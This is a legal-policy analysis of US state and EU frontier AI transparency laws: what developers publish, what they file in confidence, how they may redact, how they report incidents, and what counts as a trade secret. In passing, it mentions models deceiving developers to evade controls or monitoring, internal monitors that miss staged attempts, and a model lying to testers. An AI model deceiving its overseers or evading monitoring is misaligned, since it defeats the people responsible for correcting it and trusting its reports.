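Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, for example to write the code for a successor. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets by notifying Cal OES in writing. Because the duty covers only assessments the company carries out, how much the state learns depends on how often and how thoroughly the company assesses these risks.

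Cal OES must limit access to these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. It must review developers' incident reports, but the act does not require it to review the summaries. The act also permits Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention the summaries. A summary could therefore reach only a few officials. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

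All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
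- unauthorised access to, or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as long as nobody was hurt. Signatories of the EU Code would have to report it. California also requires much less detail in its reports than the EU does. They must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, but no root-cause analysis. Cal OES may also designate a federal law or guidance document with standards at least as strict, and a developer could then comply by following that instead, even if it didn't involve reporting anything to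 California.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's general law on access to government documents. The exemption has no public-interest test, unlike the EU's exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on public access, and the legislature's stated reason was that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason fits a report on an unfolding emergency better than a routine summary of a risk assessment. The exemption applies to the state's copy, so a developer can still publish its own filing.

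From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblower complaints. Because so few companies are above the threshold and the definition of an incident is so narrow, Cal OES may struggle to write much more than a count without identifying someone. Neither report includes the internal-use summaries.

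### What the legislature took out

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued for "trust but verify" and didn't endorse or oppose any bill. Its main historical warnings came from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed it, and ExxonMobil called global warming projections speculative while its own researchers predicted warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that disclosure is necessary but not enough, since a company can distort what it discloses unless someone independent checks.

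The report recommended that developers be more open about how they obtain training data, manage risk, protect model weights and test models before release, and that they disclose the safety cases behind their decisions about model safety. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers, which averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about safeguards. The report often favored disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harms, but it said a government agency or a certified auditor might sometimes be the better audience.

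An earlier draft of SB 53 followed this advice much more closely. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes the text with the amendments agreed at that stage.

| Subject | July 2025 text | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "Specific detail" on each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Test results | Results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries |
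| Decision to release | The reasoning, and the limits of the assessments behind it | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they may disclose | Extent of their involvement |
| Risk from internal use | Assessments posted online | Summaries filed with Cal OES in confidence |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
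| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated violations of the gravest kind | $1 million per violation |

The clause in the third row matters most for outside readers. It would have required a developer to publish its reasoning for releasing each model, which is the core of a safety argument, but the law as signed has no equivalent. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, traced the clause directly to the California report's passage on safety cases.

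The audit would have provided a check on redactions. Each large developer would have had to give an independent auditor access to everything it had produced to comply with the act, presumably including the unredacted text. The auditor would have judged whether the company had followed its protocol (the July name for the framework) and listed any places where the protocol was too vague to tell, a criticism that a framework like Birch's could have drawn. The public would have learned little directly, because only a high-level summary would have gone to the Attorney General, and that summary was exempt from the Public Records Act. The committee argued in July that relying on developers' self-assessment was like letting students mark their own exams, and the 2030 start date was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. By September, both the audit and the public posting of internal-use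 assessments had been removed from the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opposition concerns. The legislature returned to the subject of auditors in separate laws in 2026.

The redaction clause barely changed between July and September. It kept the permitted grounds, the duty to describe redactions and the five-year rule, and it now also covers smaller frontier developers. The amendments reduced what developers have to write, so there is less to redact. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected. They argued that making developers justify redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose trade secrets or security information. They also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the Cal OES filings. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it competition could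 push companies to scale back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

### Penalties, whistleblowers and enforcement

Because no one audits these documents and no official reads the full text, the main legal check on a misleading document is the ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the act requires, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. It should also cover a false explanation for a redaction, such as citing cybersecurity to hide a failed test.

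The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief isn't enough if the developer's evidence pointed the other way. The ban's weakness is that it covers only statements. A half-truth can mislead, but a developer that stays silent on a subject, as Birch did, may not have made a statement at all.

A violation can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also explain their redactions and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the National Law Review notes that the act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. A watchdog group that finds a suspicious gap can still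 publicise it and complain to the Attorney General.

A developer's own staff are the people most likely to know that it has abused the redaction clause. The act forbids developers to silence or punish "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An unnecessary redaction violates the act, so a covered employee who had read the deleted text could report it. These provisions don't protect employees who go to a journalist.

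If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the September amendments removed contractors from these protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that this leaves out outside auditors and the red-teamers whom companies hire to attack their models. The July text would also have stopped developers from using contracts to keep such firms from going to the Attorney General.

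There is little evidence of SB 53 being enforced. The Criterion AI's *California AG AI Accountability Unit*, a blog post summarising a Reuters interview from February 2026, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI oversight programme and investigating xAI over non-consensual sexual images generated by its Grok chatbot. That investigation seems unrelated to SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover such images.

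The Midas Project's allegation about OpenAI in September 2026 is closer to the act's subject. If OpenAI committed in its framework to publishing risk assessments and then failed to publish them, it could face a penalty for not following its own framework, and perhaps for an incomplete transparency report. But this is a watchdog's claim, and a penalty would require a lawsuit by the Attorney General. The act doesn't require the Attorney General to announce investigations or respond publicly to complaints, so the public would see a lawsuit but might not learn of an inquiry that ended with the company quietly correcting its documents.

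## How do New York and Illinois divide public from confidential material?

New York adopted most of California's rules on which documents are posted and which are filed, including the redaction clause, and Illinois added an outside auditor. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though the audits don't start until 2028.

### New York's RAISE Act

Older summaries of New York's law are unreliable because the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed a rewrite she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The rewrite repealed and replaced the original article.

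The December version of New York's law gave officials more material than the final act does. It required a large developer to publish a redacted safety protocol and send the same redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, another law firm's summary of the same version, also mentions audits, a right for the state to request the unredacted protocol, and a start date of 1 July 2027. The final act dropped all of this. It also has no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

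New York's current law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, requires a large developer to publish a framework and to publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Its size thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten framework topics match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical.

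California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" each one. Birch, the invented developer that kept its monitor's miss rate out of its framework, could probably satisfy California with one careful, general sentence, but New York's Attorney General could argue that a single sentence isn't detailed enough. No court has considered the difference, but a company that uses one framework for the whole country would be wise to write it to New York's standard. New York's transparency report requirement is no more demanding than California's, since both states accept summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

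New York's redaction clause matches California's, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to describe what was redacted and five-year rule. New York doesn't define "necessary" either. But its legislature found that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", which favours a strict reading.

Because the two states' redaction clauses match, a developer can post one redacted framework for both, and both attorneys general can then challenge the same redaction. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York's act doesn't list an improper redaction as a separate violation, but it does penalise a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with unexplained gaps arguably isn't compliant.

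New York also adds a public register, which SB 53 lacks. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with their business names, addresses and, if they are privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see whether a company has registered and ask why if it hasn't. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is very small compared with the $500 million revenue threshold. The act keeps companies' contact details off the published list but doesn't make clear whether the ownership information will appear.

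### What New York's regulator receives

In New York, the confidential filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Like Cal OES, DIGIT receives internal-use summaries and incident reports.

The internal-use summaries are due every three months. Current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to give notice of a reasonable one. The act requires DIGIT to review incident reports but not the summaries, and California's law doesn't require review of the summaries either.

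New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days. New York's definition of an incident is as narrow as California's, so New York would learn of the same few events sooner. DIGIT may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, but the developer must then send DIGIT copies of whatever it reports under that standard.

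New York can share its filings more widely than California can. The amending bill printed by the New York State Assembly (2026) lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. However, New York can exempt the reports only from its own public records law. Once another state holds a copy, that state's law would presumably govern who can request it, so DIGIT would need some assurance of confidentiality before sending one.

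The bill's exemption from the public records law also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers incident reports and reports of internal-use assessments made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But the duty to file those assessments is in section 1422, while section 1421 deals with published documents. A journalist could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't cover the assessment summaries. The argument would probably fail, because it would leave this part of the exemption protecting nothing, and the act elsewhere requires DIGIT to set up a confidential channel for the summaries. New York's records law also has a general exception for trade secrets.

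### Who can demand the full text in New York?

The act gives no official an express right to demand the unredacted version of a published document. As in California, the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or sue to obtain it. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

Unlike Cal OES, DIGIT could require companies to send in their frameworks without waiting for the legislature. The act lets it write regulations and lists "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" among the requirements it may consider. The act doesn't specify whether companies would have to send complete or redacted copies. Redacted copies would give officials nothing they couldn't already read online. Complete copies would raise the question of whether the state could keep them confidential, since the records exemption covers incident reports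 and internal-use assessments but doesn't mention frameworks.

A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Unless DIGIT requires companies to share unredacted frameworks with the centre, or companies do so voluntarily, the centre will review the same redacted text as everyone else. It could still, for example, compare how different companies explain similar redactions.

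### Illinois: an auditor from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. The Act closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

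In Illinois, large developers will publish a framework and a transparency report, as in the other two states. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), they will also send regular summaries of internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and report incidents to both that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General gets these incident reports directly, whereas in New York DIGIT only has to consider passing them on.

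Illinois's SB 315 adds a new requirement that, from 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. California's legislature considered a similar audit in 2025 but removed it, and New York dropped its own.

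An auditor can't check compliance from the public website alone. Only someone who can read a redacted commitment can tell whether the company kept it, and even for public commitments, the evidence is in internal records such as test logs and release approvals. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill as both chambers passed it, lists requirements on "access, reporting, retention, and publication" for the audits. So the act regulates what auditors may read, and some account of the results should become public. The summary doesn't specify whether that account is the auditor's whole report or a shorter version, or what the company may cut from it.

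That difference matters to outside readers. A full report might list each commitment, the evidence the auditor saw, and any access the company refused. A short public statement might include only the conclusion that the company complied in all material respects. With only that conclusion, readers would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Still, a requirement to publish anything goes further than California's abandoned audit requirement, which wouldn't have let the public request the audit summary.

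How far the audit can check redactions depends on what "compliance" covers. If the auditor checks the company against the whole act, and Illinois has copied the redaction clause along with the rest of the template, the audit should cover whether each redaction was necessary and properly described. If the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework, an unjustified redaction could go unreported.

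In the narrower kind of audit, an auditor with the full text could check whether Alder had carried out the plan in its deleted paragraph. Birch promised only to monitor internal use with automated tools, and it does. The auditor might see the miss rate in Birch's records and still find the company fully compliant, because Birch never committed to a better one. This kind of audit favors companies whose frameworks promise little, unless the law also requires the frameworks to be detailed.

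Employees in Illinois may be able to fill some of that gap. The act creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so employees can raise concerns without waiting for the yearly audit.

### Auditors elsewhere: California and the White House

California's two newer AI auditing measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, date from September 2026. In their 2025 forms, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that also took reports of auditor misconduct, and SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify developers. Those outlines don't show what an auditor must keep secret, and bills can change a great deal before signature, as SB 53 did. Enrolment or approval also doesn't entitle auditors to read a developer's documents. SB 53 as signed requires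 no audit, so under that act an auditor's access and freedom to publish depend on the contract with the developer.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also involves an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The reported terms do not require companies to publish the auditor's findings or any other safety document. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that kept its auditor's report entirely private would apparently not be breaking it.

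### The four regimes compared

The EU column describes companies that have signed the Code. The Illinois entries marked "probably" are based on the act's close resemblance to the other two state laws.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is public** | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Framework and transparency report | Framework "in detail", transparency report, list of registered large developers | Framework, transparency report, audit results in some form from 2028 |
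| **What is filed in confidence** | Framework, Model Report and incident reports, to the AI Office | Internal-use summaries and incident reports, to Cal OES | Internal-use summaries and incident reports, to DIGIT | Internal-use summaries and incident reports, to the state emergency agency; incident reports also to the Attorney General (probably confidential) |
| **Permitted grounds for cuts** | In public summaries: protecting safeguards, security and sensitive commercial information. In the filed Model Report: national security law | Own trade secrets, own cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, federal or state law | Same as California | Probably the same as California |
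| **Duty to mark or justify cuts** | None for public summaries | Describe the kind of material and the reason, as far as the secret allows | Same as California | Probably the same as California |
| **Who can see the full text** | AI Office, and experts it appoints | No outsider routinely; Attorney General through an investigation or lawsuit | Same as California, unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring full frameworks | Independent auditor from 2028, within the act's access rules |

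Under all four regimes, the company makes the initial decision about what to withhold, and no official approves a public document before it is published. Each regime allows companies to withhold text for security reasons and to protect some form of commercial secrecy. None clearly requires a developer to publish its full argument for releasing a model.

A company subject to all four regimes could meet every duty without anyone outside it comparing the full text with the public version. In Illinois, the auditor could make that comparison from 2028 if the audit covers redactions.

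## What counts as a trade secret in a safety document?

California and New York both let a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it must publish, but California's law, SB 53, doesn't define the term. A California court would most naturally use the definition in the state's Uniform Trade Secrets Act. A company that operates nationally might think first of the federal definition, which applies under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). In the EU, the definition comes from Directive 2016/943, which member states have written into their national laws. The U.S. Code (2021) contains the federal wording, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces California's.

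| | Federal law | California | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | Not "generally known" to, or "readily ascertainable through proper means" by, someone else who could profit from it | Not "generally known" to the public or to others who could profit from it | Not "generally known among or readily accessible to" people who normally deal with that kind of information |
| **Value** | "Independent economic value, actual or potential", that comes from the secrecy | Same words as federal law | "Commercial value because it is secret" |
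| **Protection** | The owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret | Efforts to keep it secret that are "reasonable under the circumstances" | "Reasonable steps under the circumstances" by the person lawfully in control of it |

Under all three definitions, the value has to come from the secrecy, and a California court has applied that requirement strictly. An engineer was convicted of stealing a trade secret after he left his job with the "master key" to a DVD copy-protection system. According to Proskauer's *People v. Laiwala* (2004), the Court of Appeal reversed the conviction because nobody had shown that the key itself, as opposed to the system, got its value from being secret. By the same logic, a developer that claims secrecy for a number in a safety document should have to show that the number itself is valuable, not just the model it describes.

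The federal definition of a trade secret excludes facts that outsiders could easily work out for themselves. Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had made the defendant prove that the information was easy to discover, when the owner should have had to prove that it wasn't. Snell & Wilmer's *Anything but Uniform* (2015) notes that California left this element out of its definition, and the state's standard jury instructions, which FormsWorkflow lists, treat easy discovery as a defence. So a developer would usually prefer California's definition. But a dispute over a redaction has no defendant accused of theft to raise that defence, and SB 53 permits only cuts that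 are "necessary to protect" a secret, so the developer should probably have to justify its claim.

New York's courts have traditionally used an older definition, from the 1939 legal treatise *Restatement of Torts*. It covers information that a business uses continuously, such as a formula or a customer list, and excludes information about single events. If that definition governs the redaction clause in the RAISE Act, a one-off test result would be unlikely to qualify.

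### Exceptions for revealing wrongdoing

The EU Directive contains the broadest exceptions. Under Article 5, a court must reject a trade-secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided they acted to protect the general public interest. The article also protects freedom of expression, including that of the media, and workers who tell their representatives what those representatives need to know. The preamble leaves courts free to excuse a person who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met the conditions.

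The wrongdoing exception fits some leaks from an AI company better than others. A model deceiving its testers isn't, by itself, misconduct by the company. But if the company told the AI Office that it had found no deception, an employee who revealed the test results would be exposing wrongdoing. An employee who leaked an unflattering failure rate that the company had reported honestly would have to rely on freedom of expression instead.

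Article 5 protects the person who reveals a secret but doesn't require the company to publish anything. Under Article 1, the Directive does not affect EU or national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest.

American protection for people who disclose trade secrets is narrower. The DTSA gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover giving the same document to a newspaper. Under California's Evidence Code, an owner may refuse to reveal a trade secret in court only if the refusal wouldn't tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

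### Seven items, from strongest claim to weakest

No court appears to have ruled on whether any of these items in a frontier safety document is a trade secret. The judgments below are analysis, and a court with real evidence could disagree.

Architecture, the design of the network, has the strongest claim to being a trade secret. Rivals could copy a good design without paying for the experiments that led to it, and developers guard theirs closely. But the claim only covers details that others don't know. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each query, are well known in the industry, so a developer gives away little by mentioning that it built one. A company that releases its weights for download has no claim, since anyone can read the architecture from the files.

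Data-filtering methods have nearly as strong a claim to being trade secrets. Some developers remove text about dangerous subjects, such as certain pathogens, before training so that the model never learns it. Finding a filter that does this without ruining the model's general knowledge of biology takes expensive trial and error, and a rival could immediately apply the finished method to its own data. The fact that a developer filters its data is harder to claim as a secret, because most developers do.

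xAI's pending lawsuit against a California law on training data shows what a developer would have to prove. According to SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care about where AI training data*, xAI claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its cleaning methods were trade secrets. It argued that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset it lacked, it "would almost certainly acquire that dataset". PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A developer could fix that by alleging specifics, though it would have to file them under seal.

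Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a disputed trade secret. A rival that knows this number and the model's abilities can estimate how efficient the developer's methods are, and may guess how large its next model will be. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that developers are least open about "upstream" matters such as data and compute, and that their openness varies most there. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) quoted this finding in a court brief. The variation weakens the trade secret claim, because a company can less easily show that its figure is valuable if some of its rivals publish theirs.

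Outsiders such as the research group Epoch AI also estimate compute from chips, costs and training time. Their estimates can be off by a large factor, so the exact figure is still hard to discover, but they reduce the value of hiding a rounded one. A safety argument rarely needs more than a rounded figure. Even the argument that a new model is barely more dangerous than the last because it used only slightly more compute depends on the ratio of the two training runs' compute, which reveals less than either total.

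Whether a safeguard's failure rate is a trade secret is also disputed, for reasons that depend on who can measure it. Outsiders can attack a released chatbot's filters and count how often the attacks succeed. California's statute, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), provides that reverse engineering alone isn't an improper way to learn a secret. A company's terms of use may still forbid such testing. Only the company can measure the miss rate of an internal monitor like Alder's. That rate is secret in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear what a competitor would gain from knowing it.

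Evaluation scores have a weak claim to trade secret status once a model is on the market. Developers publish their scores on well-known benchmarks as advertising, and any customer can run the same tests. The claim is stronger for an unreleased model, because a rival could use the scores to learn how far behind it is and time its own launch, but the scores lose most of that value when the model is released. The questions in a private test may remain valuable for years, even if the score doesn't.

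The number of red-team attempts to break the safeguards has a very weak claim to being a trade secret, because a rival would learn from it only roughly how much the developer spent on testing. But the number largely determines how much a reader can conclude when every attempt fails. If all *n* attempts failed, and the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the highest success rate still consistent with the result (at 95% confidence) is about 3/*n*. That is nearly 10% for 30 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

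A finding that a model behaved badly, for example that it lied to its testers about what it had done, has the weakest claim to being a trade secret. The company would want to keep it quiet mostly because of what customers, journalists and regulators would think. The cause of the behaviour can have a much stronger claim. If the developer traced the lying to a particular step in training, a rival who learned this could avoid that step without making the same mistake first. Under the official commentary to the model law behind California's statute, costly research showing that a process doesn't work can be a trade secret because it can be very valuable to a competitor. The developer could therefore cut the paragraph on causes and still publish the one on what the model did.

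### Should findings about risk ever be secret?

Some findings have only a weak claim to trade-secret protection under the ordinary definitions, so a simpler rule might be that developers can never claim it for findings about risk. Findings here are results, such as failure rates or records of bad behaviour, not the methods that produced them.

In a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court reasoned that trade-secret law protects a company's edge over its competitors but doesn't protect the company from bad news about its product. If publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the Court said, the company loses money because customers value the product less. It hasn't lost an edge over competitors, so the government hasn't taken its trade secret.

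The footnote concerned compensation, so it doesn't settle how to read the statutes. The federal definition refers to people who can gain from the "disclosure or use" of the information, and a rival could gain from disclosure of a high failure rate by quoting it in a sales pitch. The EU Directive's preamble is broader still. Under it, information has commercial value if disclosure would harm the holder's "business or financial interests". But if the definitions were read this broadly, every hidden product defect would be a trade secret, and it is hard to imagine a court accepting that.

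The rule also assumes that hiding a risk finding mainly spares the developer bad news. This is true of the fact that a model lied to its testers, or of a count of failed attacks, but not of research showing which approaches fail, because competitors would pay for it. The rule can still work if it treats such research as method rather than as a finding, as it does the cause of the lying.

The case for the rule also depends on who bears the risk. A customer who dislikes a developer's secrecy can buy from someone else, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model. They have a strong claim to know about dangers that others impose on them. A developer could answer that officials can read the findings in confidence and act for the public, which is roughly the EU's approach. That only works if officials have the time and expertise to act on what they read,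 and if nobody outside ever notices something they miss. The tobacco companies' history of denial makes it hard to leave the decision to developers in the meantime.

The final premise, that a developer can publish a finding without revealing the method, is the easiest to attack, because some results reveal a good part of the design. Suppose a developer screens conversations with two filters, one that reads the user's text and one that reads the model's internal activity. If it reports that 20% of attacks get past the text filter and only 1% get past both, rivals learn that it reads internal activity and that doing so works very well. Similarly, a failure rate that rises sharply for conversations above a certain length would suggest that the filter reads only the beginning.

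A developer can choose how to break down its safeguards' failure rate. It can publish the rates for each kind of harm, which the public needs, without the rates for each component, which would reveal the design to rivals. For example, a developer could report that 1% of attacks got through overall, with 0.5% for cyberattacks and 4% for biology, without disclosing that it uses two filters. It shouldn't publish only the overall figure, because an average of 1% could hide the 4%. If the figures for each harm would also expose the method, rounding them or giving a range will usually prevent that.

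Current law might still protect a rare finding that reveals the method however much it is rounded, so it is a little too strong to say that findings are never trade secrets. A better rule is a presumption that the developer publishes a finding unless it can show that every useful version would reveal how the system works. Alder fails that test, because "Our monitor misses about a third of staged attempts" reveals nothing about how the monitor works, although the plan to improve it might. Legislatures can go further than the trade secret definitions, and some laws on medicines and chemicals list kinds of safety data that a company can never keep secret.

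### How far can a state force disclosure?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and *Monsanto* established that this protection can cover trade secrets. Pesticide makers had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a product. Monsanto objected to the agency's power to publish the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

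To decide whether there had been a taking, the Court considered the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, which proved decisive. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute promised confidentiality for material that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted before 1972 wasn't a taking, because the law had made no such promise. Nor was disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the statute in 1978, because companies then knew that the EPA might disclose their data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell their pesticides. The Court also refused to block the statute, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

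Tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required them to report each brand's ingredients other than tobacco, in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent heavily on developing their recipes and keeping them secret. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, affirmed a ruling that blocked the law. The lead opinion found that the companies reasonably expected Massachusetts to protect their recipes, that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and that the public health benefit was too speculative. It also didn't accept that permission to keep selling cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange, although registration had been one for Monsanto.

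The Ninth Circuit was more favorable to disclosure in a case about drug prices. An Oregon law requires drug companies to report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes it and may include trade secrets if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. The court upheld the law 2–1 in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, reasoned that a company that valued its secrets more than its Oregon sales could stop selling there. The industry had also challenged the whole law rather than a particular disclosure. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, explains that such a challenge is much harder to win because some disclosures under the law might not upset anyone's reasonable expectations.

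The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon ruling. On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). xAI, which has an interest in the outcome, filed a brief in March (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day*, 2026).

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

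California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no clause that lets developers redact trade secrets.

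xAI sued on 29 December 2025, and posted a brief summary of its own the next day that it described as revealing no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would amount to a taking, that the law compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that terms such as "dataset" were unconstitutionally vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He did find that xAI had the right to sue, partly because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it.

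On the takings claim, the judge found that xAI had offered generalities about the industry and no specific secret. Competitors' summaries also weaken xAI's case. Before the ruling, Bahrad Sokhansanj noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If the Attorney General accepts those, xAI would probably have to explain why its summary would reveal more.

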